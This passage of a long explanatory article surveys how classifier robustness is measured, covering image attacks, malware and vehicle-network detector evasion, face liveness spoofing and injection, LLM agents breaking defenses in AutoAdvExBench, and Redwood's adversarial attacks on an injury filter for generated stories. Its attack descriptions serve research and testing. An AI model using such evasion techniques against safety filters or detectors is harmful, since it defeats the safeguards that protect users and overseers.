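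The diagonal of this matrix counts the images that were still classified correctly under attack. The other entries can depend on where the attack's search started, because an attack that only looks for an error stops at the first wrong class it reaches. A cat in the "dog" column might have ended up in the "truck" column if the search had started elsewhere. The 30 cats in the "truck" column are therefore only a minimum for the number of cats that an attacker could get classified as trucks.

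A filter with two outcomes has only one wrong answer for each input, so this problem doesn't arise. But filling both rows of its matrix with attacked inputs assumes that the senders of harmless messages are attacking it too. If only the senders of harmful messages attack, the operator should use attacked inputs for the harmful row and ordinary ones for the harmless row. Precision calculated from those rows and adjusted for the base rate then describes what moderators would see during an attack.

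Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, propose a matrix that records every class an attacker can reach. They set a tolerance τ for the size of the change. For each image and each class j, they search within the tolerance for a version of the image that the classifier puts in class j. The entry in row i and column j of their tolerance-region confusion matrix is

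Cᵢⱼ = the number of images of true class i from which class j is reachable.

Dividing by the number of images in class i turns this into a share. One image can count in several columns, so the shares in a row can add up to more than 100%.

In a toy problem with four classes of points on a plane, the ordinary confusion matrix has every point on the diagonal, meaning the classifier labels them all correctly. Yet small changes to the points in class 0 can make the classifier assign about 74% of them to class 1 and about 14% to class 2, but none to class 3.

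The diagonal of this matrix counts the images from which the true class is reachable, including those the classifier already gets right without any change. Diagonal entries can therefore never be lower than ordinary accuracy, and they rise as the tolerance grows. Worst-case robust accuracy requires that no wrong class be reachable, so the overall diagonal share does not measure it, although Kuriabov and colleagues call that share a measure of robust accuracy.

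The other entries give limits on that figure. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the shares of a row's images from which each wrong class is reachable, then the robust accuracy r for that class satisfies

1 − (c₁ + c₂ + …) ≤ r ≤ 1 − max(c₁, c₂, …).

The lower limit, which is zero if the sum exceeds 1, applies if different images are vulnerable to each wrong class. The upper limit applies if the same images are vulnerable to all of them. For class 0 in the toy problem, robust accuracy is between 12% and 26%. The true figure may be lower because the entries come from searches that can miss a reachable class.

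Kuriabov and colleagues also tried the method on 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, another standard collection. They measured the size of a change with a formula that favors altering pixels close together, so their tolerances do not correspond to 8/255. For each classifier, they added up the entries off the diagonal and divided by the number of images times the number of classes. With ten classes, this measure of vulnerability ranges from 0 to 0.9.

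| Classifier | Tolerance 120 | Tolerance 350 | Tolerance 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| Decision tree | 0.045 | 0.073 | 0.098 |
| Logistic regression | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.278 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.280 | 0.737 | 0.900 |

The neural network was the most accurate on unaltered digits but by far the most vulnerable to attack. At the highest tolerance, an attacker could get practically every image misclassified as any wrong class they chose.

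The comparison is probably unfair to the neural network, however, because the researchers could follow its gradients directly. For the other three classifiers, they trained a neural network to imitate each one, searched for changes that fooled the imitation, and then checked whether those changes also fooled the original. This kind of attack can fail because the imitation is inaccurate, even when the original could be fooled. The random forest may be more robust, but confirming that would require an attack designed for random forests.

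### Language models as attackers

Adaptive attacks take expert time, because someone has to read the paper behind each defense, understand its code and find where the gradient is lost. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test whether language models can do this work. An agent, meaning a language model that can write and run programs, receives a defense's paper and code and must produce altered images that fool the defended classifier.

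To find defenses, the researchers filtered 612,495 scientific papers down to 211 that described sufficiently different defenses and had public code. They couldn't get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it depended on outdated software. This left 51 working versions of defenses from 46 papers. They added 24 defenses from a Google self-study course, which presents ideas from the research literature as short, clear exercises.

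| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

In the final version of the study by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), the two Claude models, made by Anthropic, were almost equally good at the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many of the real defenses. A test made only of exercises would have missed most of the progress between them. In the first version of the study, the best agent broke 21% of the real defenses.

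Language models have become much better at long programming tasks since those tests, so a current agent could probably score well above 37%. Some of the benchmark's defenses also have published attacks that a model could have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues found that this made little difference to the early agents, whose success rate hardly improved even when they were given the attack paper with the defense. A stronger model might benefit more from the published attacks.

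The researchers warn that a success on the benchmark doesn't prove that a published defense is broken, because they may have run some defenses with poor settings or in simplified form. A developer who runs an agent against a new defense knows the right settings, so any image the agent finds within the limit that fools the classifier is a real failure.

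## Malware and intrusion detectors facing inputs that must still work

Any combination of pixel values is a valid image, so an attacker who calculates a useful change to an image can save the result and use it. A modified program or network message must still work. Changing one byte can stop a program from running, while adding a large block of data may not affect what it does. A small limit on the size of the change, like the 8/255 used for images, would therefore allow many changes that break the program and forbid many that leave it working.

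Most malware detectors first convert a program into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. DREBIN, a widely studied detector for Android apps, checks for features such as permissions, web addresses and calls to sensitive functions, and records a 1 for each one it finds and a 0 for each one it doesn't. In a 2025 competition that used DREBIN's features, the list had 1,461,078 entries. A tester can change a 0 to a 1 directly, but an attacker has to build a working app that produces the changed list.

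### Four conditions on a real attack

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what an altered object must satisfy before it counts as a real attack. They distinguish the feature space, which contains the vectors, from the problem space, which contains the actual programs, documents or images. An attack in the problem space has to meet four conditions:

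- **Available changes.** The attacker must be able to make the change. Adding code to a program is usually safer than removing code it may need.
- **Preserved function.** The altered program must still do what the original did. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice the altered program has to pass a set of tests.
- **Plausibility.** The result must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
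- **Survival of preprocessing.** The change must survive automatic steps such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs.

Let z be the original program, T a sequence of changes, and φ the step that turns a program into a feature vector. The set of allowed changes is then

A(z) = { T(z) : T(z) meets all four conditions },

and the classifier receives

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

Here x is the original feature vector, δ is the change the attacker wanted, and η is everything else that changed because the program has to work, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

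Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags any app with a total above zero. A malicious app scores 5. Adding two features with a weight of −3 each would lower its score to −1, and the app would pass. But if the code behind those features needs an extra permission with a weight of 2, the modified app scores 1 and the detector still flags it. Such side effects can also help the attacker, and it is rarely possible to calculate them exactly in advance.

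### How tests on feature vectors mislead

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a successful attack on the feature vector also exists. An attack on the vector is not enough, because the attacker must still turn the altered vector into a working program. This step is easy for images, since an attacker can set each pixel independently. For programs, the altered vector may match no real file, and a test that counts it as a successful attack overstates the risk.

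A test on feature vectors can also understate the risk if its limits exclude changes that a real attacker could make. Testers often limit how many features may change, but one added piece of working code can change many at once, and the attacker has no reason to keep the number low.

SecSVM is a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads the weights more evenly across the features, so that an attacker has to change more of them. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked both detectors with full knowledge of how they worked, by adding code from harmless apps to malicious ones. They had to change more features to fool SecSVM, but the altered apps were about as inconspicuous in size and other statistics as those that fooled DREBIN. Every altered app their tool managed to build got past its target detector. They concluded that counting changed features had led to an overestimate of SecSVM's robustness.

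The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the tool crashed. The researchers also checked only that the altered apps installed and started, and relied on the design of the changes to preserve everything else. Even so, SecSVM looks like a poor choice against this attacker, because it also caught less malware than DREBIN before the attack (4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, compared with 5,330).

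The 2025 competition tested detectors both ways. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, report the results, including those for their own system, also called DeepTrust, which won the feature-vector contest. It passes each app through a sequence of differently trained neural networks and uses only one network's answer. The table gives the share of malware detected when the attacker could change up to 100 features. Each of the four detectors wrongly flagged less than 1% of harmless apps.

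| Detector | Unaltered malware | Altered feature vectors | Altered working apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |

C-PCT, a neural network designed for regular retraining, did worse than SecSVM on altered vectors but three times as well on altered apps. Some of the gap between the vector and app results must come from what the attackers knew. The attacker who altered vectors knew the features and could check the detector's score without limit, while the attacker who altered apps knew neither the features nor the model. DeepTrust's 77.7% is therefore encouraging against an uninformed attacker, but it is little evidence of how the detector would do against one who has studied it.

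Adding to a program is easier than removing from it, so another defense is a monotonic detector, whose score never falls when someone adds a feature. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any robust detector amounts to a monotonic one working on suitable features, but finding those features is hard. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a monotonic detector for Windows that raised many false alarms and detected 13% less malware on average.

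### Training on files from the future

A malware detector can also get a misleading score when nobody attacks it. Malware comes in families of close variants, and new families keep appearing. If a tester splits a collection at random into training and test sets, the training set will contain relatives of most of the test files, including some that appeared later and would not be available to a detector in real use.

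In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, close to estimates for Android apps in general. They tested DREBIN and MaMaDroid, which detects malware from the pattern of calls between an app's functions. In the table, the training and test sets have the same share of malware.

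| How the apps were split | Share of malware | DREBIN, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–16 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| At random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–16 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Putting the apps in chronological order lowered DREBIN's F1 by a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half when the share of malware was realistic. It hardly changed either score when 90% of the apps were malware, because precision, and therefore F1, depends on the share of malware. A program that flagged every app would have an F1 of 0.95 on a test set with 90% malware and 0.18 on one with 10%. MaMaDroid's F1 of 0.96 looks excellent on its own but is barely better than flagging everything. The original MaMaDroid paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99 in a test with 86% malware.

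Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules. All training files must be older than all test files. The harmless and malicious files in each test period must come from the same dates. The test set must contain a realistic share of malware, although developers may choose a different share for training. The second rule is easy to overlook, but breaking it can inflate scores. When the malware was in the right time order but the harmless apps came from a different period, DREBIN scored 0.77 and MaMaDroid 0.65, well above their realistic scores. A detector can do well on such a test partly by learning to tell old apps from new ones.

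They also introduced a measure of how well a detector holds up over time. If f(k) is the F1 score in month k of N months of testing, the area under time is

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [ f(k) + f(k + 1) ] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1.

Over 24 months, the score was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used DREBIN's features. With the random split, DREBIN and the neural network had looked about equally good. An extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even detectors retrained on newer files to counter this decay may not perform consistently over time.

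### When the three rules are not enough

The same detectors can score very differently on two Android collections that both follow all three rules. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons, one of which is the choice of years. MalScan, a detector that also analyzes how an app's functions are connected, had an AUT of 0.42 when they trained it on apps from 2015 and tested it on apps from 2016, and 0.83 when they moved both dates forward by two years. They recommend reporting the mean and spread over several such splits.

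A detector can also score well by recognizing where apps come from. Chow and colleagues took harmless apps from one group of markets and malicious apps from another, for both training and testing. When they swapped the markets in the test set, the F1 of the best of five detectors fell from 0.936 to 0.076. The detector had mostly learned to recognize the market. Arp and colleagues had found the same problem with a smaller change in the source of the malware. Chow and colleagues also reviewed existing Android collections and found that 95% violated at least three of their recommendations.

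Labels can also make a test too easy. Researchers usually label files with VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products, and discard files that only a few products flag. In AndroZoo, a large public collection of Android apps, requiring four detections removes more than 56% of the files that at least one product flagged. The remaining malware tends to be the kind that existing products already recognize.

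### Malware that antivirus products first missed

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) addresses several of these problems with a public collection of 3,238,315 files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The files include Windows programs, Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. The training set has 2,626,000 files from the first 52 weeks, and the test set has 606,000 from the following 12 weeks. Each week has the same number of files, half of them malicious.

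The researchers also collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first. In a scan a month or more later, at least five products without known business ties flagged each file. This "challenge set" contains no harmless files, so the researchers combined it with the 303,000 harmless files from the ordinary test set. They did the same with 2,709 test files from malware families that were absent from the training set.

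The classifier is a standard one made of many decision trees, trained on the whole training set. The table gives the area under its precision-recall curve. Random guessing would give an area equal to the share of malware in the test set.

| Malicious files in the test | Number | Share of all files | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
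| New families | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| First missed by antivirus products | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.572 |

Part of the drop from 0.997 to 0.572 comes from the lower share of malware. But malware was even rarer in the test on new families, where the area was 0.899, so the files in the challenge set must be much harder to detect.

The area under the ROC curve supports this, because it does not depend on the share of malware. It fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.954 on the challenge set, so the chance that a malicious file scores lower than a harmless one rose from about 0.3% to 4.6%. Joyce and colleagues also give the ordinary figure as 0.9949 in one place, which would make the starting point 0.5% and the increase about ninefold.

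The true gap may be larger, because the challenge files come from all 64 weeks and many are older than some of the training files. This breaks TESSERACT's first rule and probably makes those files easier to detect. The set also includes only malware that antivirus products eventually caught. A malicious file that they never flagged would count as harmless in EMBER2024.

Nobody designed these files to fool this classifier, so the test does not measure its worst-case performance. EMBER2024 contains feature vectors, not the files themselves, which researchers have to download separately from VirusTotal. Anyone who attacks only the published vectors will run into the problem Pierazzi and colleagues described.

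### False alarms and misses in a vehicle network

Cars present a similar problem on a smaller scale. The electronic units that control a car's engine, brakes and lights exchange messages over a Controller Area Network (CAN). Each message has an identifier, a length and up to eight bytes of data, but no proof of who sent it. An attacker who gains access to the network can therefore send false messages, and researchers have built intrusion detectors to spot them.

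In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) tested five such detectors on recordings from a real vehicle. They used a gradient attack to change each data byte by at most 5, on a scale from 0 to 255, and left the identifier and length alone so that the message stayed valid. They altered harmless messages to cause false alarms and malicious ones to cause misses, and measured the two separately. The table shows the results for malicious messages meant to switch on the reversing light.

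| Detector | Flagged harmless messages, under attack | Missed malicious messages, under attack | Missed malicious messages, before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.4% | 95.0% | 1.8% |
| Random forest | 0.5% | 92.7% | 1.7% |
| XGBoost | 1.0% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Extra trees | 0.3% | 50.3% | 1.8% |
| Neural network | 0.4% | 45.5% | 11.0% |

The attack rarely caused false alarms, but it got nearly all the malicious messages past the decision tree and almost half past the neural network. Hossain and Moriano count every missed message as a success for the attacker, even if the detector had also missed it before the attack. If the messages that the neural network missed before the attack also got through afterwards, the attack fooled it on about 39% of the messages the network had caught before.

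A single accuracy figure would hide most of this because only about 3.1% of the messages in this part of the data are malicious. Even with every message under attack, the decision tree would be 95.7% accurate and the neural network 98.2%. A detector that caught every malicious message but raised false alarms on 4.4% of the harmless ones would also be 95.7% accurate, but its errors would cause quite different harms. False alarms could trigger unnecessary safety measures or lead people to ignore the detector, while a miss lets a false command reach the car.

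The results also vary widely by type of malicious message. Hossain and Moriano recommend extra trees, a method that combines many randomized decision trees, and write that its miss rate under attack generally stayed below 60%. But their table shows a miss rate of 99.7% for messages meant to switch the reversing light off. They also report that the neural network failed completely on false engine-temperature messages. That result is based on only six altered messages, and the network had missed all 88 unaltered ones.

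The study has two weaknesses. The researchers split the messages at random, so the training set contains messages recorded after some of the test messages. They also don't claim that an altered message keeps its meaning. If the attack changes the byte that controls the light, the message may get past the detector but do nothing, so some of the misses in the table may be harmless. On the other hand, the researchers calculated the changes on a neural network and reused them against the tree-based detectors, so an attack designed for trees might succeed more often.

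### Putting a number on feasibility

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) introduces AURORA, a framework for tabular data, in which each column has a fixed meaning. AURORA is meant to measure how realistic altered inputs are and to discount the attacks that fail. The researchers tested it on a network intrusion detector with 99.74% accuracy. The detector used two numerical features, including the number of bytes sent, and two categorical ones, the protocol and the connection state.

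The table stores a category as a group of columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Attacks designed for images don't follow this rule. One such attack put values as high as 247,739 in the connection-state columns, where a real record can only have 0 or 1.

AURORA measures the distance d between the original and altered records. Switching from one category to another changes two columns and adds 2 to the distance, and numerical changes add to it after scaling. Invalid entries incur a penalty. The largest distance that AURORA treats as plausible is

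D = 2C + Σ |median of numerical feature j|,

where C is the number of categorical features and the sum runs over the numerical ones. If d is no more than D, the attack's success rate counts in full. Otherwise, with x = d − D, AURORA multiplies the rate by

- 1 − 0.9x/D, if x is at most D;
- D / [20(x − D/2)], if x is greater than D.

The image attack changed the detector's answer on 81.8% of records, but its distance was 147.22 and the limit was 4.03, so a multiplier of about 0.0014 reduced the adjusted rate to 0.12%. A version of the attack that turned its results back into valid records changed 42.9% of the answers at a distance of 4.0, just within the limit, so that rate was not reduced. A different attack, designed for tabular data, changed 89.2% of the answers while staying within the limit, which shows that the original 81.8% was too low as well as unrealistic.

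The choice of attack had a large effect on the final score, which runs from 0 to 100. In the worst case, the detector scored 73 with the invalid attacks and 13 with the valid ones. AURORA labels a score of 73 "robust", but here it mainly reflects how little the invalid attacks counted, and Silva and colleagues warn against reading it as a real measure of robustness. It would be safer for the framework to report that the detector had not been properly tested.

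The limit of 4.03 is also generous, because it allows changes to both the protocol and the connection state of every record. AURORA checks that each category is valid but not that the categories are compatible with each other, and the researchers list such dependencies as future work. It also doesn't check whether the altered traffic would still carry out the intrusion. A tester would have to generate the traffic on an isolated network to find out.

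## Face recognition checks tested against photos, screens and masks

Many banks let people open an account by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie. Software compares the two faces, but a match doesn't prove that the person in the document was in front of the camera. Someone could hold up a printed photo of the victim, play a video of them on a tablet, or wear a mask that looks like them. These are called presentation attacks, and the fake face has to fool the system through its camera.

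In presentation attack detection, a second classifier decides whether the face in front of the camera is live or an imitation. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) lists four approaches: adding special sensors, asking the user to do something, making the face matcher itself harder to fool, and looking for signs of life in the ordinary picture. Most research uses the last approach because it needs no new equipment. Testers call a detector active if the user has to do something, such as blink, and passive if it works from the picture alone.

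### A separate error rate for each type of attack

The international standard for testing these detectors is number 30107-3, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023). It defines two error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as live faces.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it flags as attacks.

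These are the miss rate and the false alarm rate under longer names, except that the APCER always refers to a single type of attack. A type, or "species" in the standard, is a set of imitations that someone makes by the same method from different people's features. Silicone masks of ten people would be one type if they all came from the same process. If a tester tries nⱼ attacks of type j and the detector misses mⱼ of them, then

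APCERⱼ = mⱼ / nⱼ.

According to ISO/IEC, evaluators should rate the types separately. The standard also defines a worst-type figure, the APCER at a given attack potential:

APCER_AP = max APCERⱼ, over the types within that attack potential.

Attack potential means the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. A test that assumes the attacker has only a home printer could therefore leave out expensive masks. The worst-type figure is the same measure as the minimum recall over input types in the message filter example, but expressed as a miss rate.

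### Why an average over types misleads

Suppose a tester tries five types of attack on a detector, 100 times each.

| Attack type | Attacks | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Photo on a phone | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Video on a tablet | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Paper mask | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Silicone mask | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All types | 500 | 63 | 12.6% |

The pooled rate of 12.6% greatly overstates the success rate of an attacker with a printer and greatly understates that of an attacker with a silicone mask. If tries are independent, the attacker with the mask has a 94% chance of getting in within three tries, compared with the 33% calculated from the pooled rate.

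Like the message filter's overall recall, the pooled rate depends on the mix of inputs. With 1,000 attacks of each of the first four types and the same miss rates, it would be only 2.2%.

ISO/IEC gives a similar example with ten attack types. One detector catches every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. Another catches 85% of every type. ISO/IEC considers the first detector worse for security, because an attacker who discovers the tenth type can get in every time. But if the operator can stop people from using that type, the first detector is the better choice, so the operator needs the results for every type as well as the worst result.

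The worst row also needs a large enough sample. A detector that truly misses 3% of printed photos would still catch all 100 in about one test in twenty. The row also needs a second test with fresh attacks, as a suspected blind spot in an X-ray classifier does, because the highest of several measured rates tends to overstate the true rate. If a detector truly missed 10% of each of five attack types, and the test used 100 attacks of each type, the highest measured rate would average between 13% and 14%.

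Some certification rules already set limits for each type of attack. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login technology, counts an attack as successful only if it passes the detector and also matches the victim's face, and defines this accept rate separately for each type. A 2018 draft required a rate below 50% for every type and below 20% for most. A 2021 revision introduced limits of 15% and 7% for two levels of certification. The detector in the table would meet the 15% limit on its pooled rate, but would fail it on silicone masks if most of the 60 missed masks also matched the victim.

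### The NIST evaluation

The largest public comparison by attack type comes from NIST, the US standards institute. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, September 2023) tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers against nine types of attack, using about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations, mostly still images. NIST set each algorithm's threshold to flag 1% of the genuine images, then measured its miss rate on each type of attack.

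The impersonation test, in which the attacker tries to pass as someone else, covered all 82 algorithms. It used five of the nine types, plus a zoomed version of one. The last column of the table shows one strong algorithm, idrnd-001 from the company ID R&D.

| Attack type | Images | Best algorithm | Its miss rate | Miss rate of idrnd-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | kakao-001 | 7% | 10% |
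| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | stcon-001 | 0% | 2% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | cyberlink-002 | 13% | 42% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | cyberlink-002 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Photo on paper or a tablet | 1,417 | Four tied | 0% | 0% |
| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | idrnd-001 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

No algorithm did best on every attack type. Idrnd-001 caught every ordinary photo attack but missed 42% of two other types. Its pooled miss rate, excluding the zoomed images, is about 29%, because type 7 makes up more than half the attacks. The plain average of its five rates is 19%. A bank that saw only these two figures would not know that an attacker could succeed 42% of the time.

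Differences between algorithms were even larger. Half of the algorithms missed at least 90% of type 1 attacks, and 13 missed every one. Idemia-011 caught every photo attack but missed 60% of type 1 attacks.

Rankings also depended on which error rate Ngan and colleagues held fixed. When they fixed the miss rate at 1% and measured how many genuine images each algorithm flagged, iproov-000 came first on type 1, with 6.9%. It was one of the 13 that had missed every attack in the other comparison, probably because NIST counts an image as flagged if the software cannot process it. The algorithm failed to process 1.6% of the genuine images, so no threshold could bring its false alarm rate down to 1%.

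Another 27 sets of results cover evasion, in which people try not to be recognized as themselves, such as to get past a watchlist. The same developers' algorithms were generally worse at detecting evasion. Even the best one missed 62% of type 4 attacks at a 1% false alarm rate.

### Picture frames, fingers and combined scores

In the ordinary photo attacks, the images usually showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands. The zoomed images left these out, and Ngan and colleagues found that error rates rose for all the algorithms. In the evasion test, the miss rate of kakao-001 rose from 1.8% to 12%. Some detectors had probably learned to rely on edges and fingers, much as the X-ray classifiers had learned to rely on chest drains. An attacker could exploit this by holding the tablet closer to the camera.

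Using several detectors together can help when they have different weaknesses. NIST added up the scores of four strong algorithms and again set the threshold for 1% false alarms. The miss rate fell from 7% for the best single algorithm to 0.4% on type 1, but only from 13% to 10% on type 4. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the four algorithms for their results on the same images.

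### Tests by the Department of Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security tested six active and 12 passive commercial detectors with human participants in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three active systems met the minimum standard for catching attacks, but only one passive system did. That passive system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and flagged fewer than 0.5% of genuine users.

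Vendors can still choose which results to advertise, and a system's result on the class of attack it handles best is an even poorer guide to security than an average. Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR's biometric PAD track* describes the company Aware's announcement that its active system had blocked every attack in classes A and B and its passive system every attack in class C. Yet Aware's passive system must have missed the minimum standard for attacks, since Paravision's was the only passive system to meet it.

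False alarm rates need the same breakdown. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive detectors on genuine selfies from 634 volunteers, taken with three models of phone. They judged each detector by its results on the phone where it performed worst. The vendors had aimed for a false alarm rate of 1%, and the benchmark was 3%.

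| Conditions | Detectors below 3% on every phone |
|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 7 of 9 |
| Automatic capture by an app | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 1 of 9 |

One detector flagged almost nobody in office light or with automatic capture. In low light, it flagged 66% of people using an iPhone, 38% using a Google phone and 4% using a Samsung. Its average flag rate over all nine combinations of phone and conditions was 12%.

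NIST's miss rates depend on thresholds set with its own genuine images, so they are a limited guide to miss rates in other conditions. In a dark room, the same thresholds might flag far more than 1% of genuine users. An operator who then raised the threshold to reduce complaints would let more attacks through.

### Video fed directly into the software

An attacker can bypass the camera with an injection attack, which feeds a digital image or video straight into the software. One way to do this is with a virtual camera, a program that the phone or computer treats as a real camera. A detector that looks for paper texture or the edge of a tablet may find nothing wrong, because the video need not have been shown on a screen. The system therefore also has to check where the data came from.

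Neither the NIST evaluation nor standard 30107-3 covers injection. The FIDO Alliance added deepfake videos to its presentation attack tests in 2023, but showing a deepfake to a camera tests a different defense from injecting one.

Standards for injection attacks are more recent. CEN, the European standards body, published a technical specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in November 2024. In July 2026, it was still the only formal specification in use for proving resistance to injection, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. An international standard based on it, ISO/IEC 25456, was in development. A separate European standard for identity checks, ETSI EN 119 461, already requires vendors to test their injection detection and document the results.

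The testing laboratory iBeta began offering tests against the European specification in June 2026 (Biometric Update, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, 2026). The international standard is planned for publication in 2027. These documents only describe how to test a product, so buyers still need its results for each type of injection. European experts quoted by Biometric Update consider injection attacks easier to scale up than presentation attacks, because an attacker who finds a way in can repeat it many times.

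### Attack types that nobody has tried

ISO/IEC warns that error rates for one set of imitations cannot be assumed to apply to another, so even a complete table of error rates covers only the types of imitation listed in it. For fingerprints, the standard estimates that known materials alone could produce tens of thousands of types, and results for all of those wouldn't apply to a new material.

If testers drew five attack types at random from everything an attacker might use, the chance that a sixth drawn the same way would have a higher miss rate than any of them would be one in six, ignoring ties. The real risk is probably higher, because attackers look for types that work.

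Developers can estimate how a detector will handle a new type of attack by holding out a known one. With five known types, they train the detector on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each type has been held out once. Suppose the detector misses 2% of paper masks after training on other paper masks, but 35% after training without any. The 35% is a better estimate of how often it might miss an unfamiliar attack. Howard and colleagues mention a 2018 video collection called SiW that includes such tests.

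The held-out type has to be very different from those used in training. Holding out matte prints while training on glossy ones, for example, would make the test too easy. The method also produces five detectors, none of which is the finished product, so it mainly tests how the developer trains detectors.

Outside testers usually can't retrain a commercial detector, but they can keep their attacks secret. NIST originally planned to keep all nine of its attack types secret, to encourage developers to defend against attacks in general. It later named only the types that several developers had handled well. Developers received a report on each algorithm they submitted but could submit at most two, which limited their chances to tune an algorithm to the hidden images. However, all nine types had already been described publicly and some developers may have trained on them, so the results don't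 reliably show how well the algorithms detect unfamiliar attacks.

A tester's skill affects the results even for a familiar type of attack. ISO/IEC notes that the miss rate can rise as a tester gains practice with the materials and how to present them, and that another tester might get a different result. A detector that stops 100 hastily made masks may still accept one that someone has spent a week improving.

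## An injury filter that missed 2 cases in 2,447, attacked by paid writers

How often a mask fools a face recognition system depends partly on how long someone has worked on the mask. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, measured this kind of effort in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The laboratory built a filter to keep injuries out of machine-written stories and timed paid writers as they tried to get an injury past it.

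### Stories in which nobody gets hurt

A language model, the generator, read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence described someone being injured and blocked it if the estimate was above a threshold. The generator tried again until a sentence passed, up to 100 times.

The researchers used injuries to stand in for the catastrophes that a future AI system must never cause. They wanted failures that ordinary people could recognize but no program could check automatically. An injury was any new harm to a person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or cut, including illness and death. A sentence also counted if it revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected.

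The classifier was a small language model with 304 million parameters. Its first training set had 166,210 snippets, each containing three sentences of fan fiction and the generator's continuation. About 10% were injurious because the researchers had searched for violent passages, such as ones with "sliced" near a weapon and no mention of food. They drew the 100,033 test snippets without that selection, and 2,447 (2.4%) were injurious. Two people labeled each test snippet, and a third settled disagreements.

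### Blocking anything above 0.18%

False alarms do little harm here because the generator can write another sentence, so the researchers looked for the lowest threshold that didn't noticeably spoil the stories. They asked readers to compare filtered and unfiltered continuations and counted a tie as half a win, so a 50% win rate for the filtered ones would mean no loss of quality. They accepted a threshold if the lower end of the 95% interval for that rate stayed above 48%.

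The resulting thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%. The final classifier's threshold was 0.18%, so it blocked any sentence to which it assigned more than about a 1 in 550 chance of being injurious. It blocked over half of the generator's proposals during normal use, yet readers preferred the filtered continuation 49.4% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues credit much of the filter's reliability to this strict threshold, which may not work as well for other tasks. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Ziegler agreed that a story can continue in many equally good ways, and guessed that such a cautious filter would hurt performance more on a task with fewer good answers.

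### Three rounds of attack

The researchers attacked the classifier in three ways and retrained it after each. They kept the training set at 166,210 snippets by removing an ordinary snippet for each one they added.

| Round | Method | Snippets added | Labeled injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writers made up snippets while watching the classifier's score | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the writers' snippets | 12,514 | 21% |
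| 3 | Writers reworked injurious snippets with a special tool | 4,904 | 62% |

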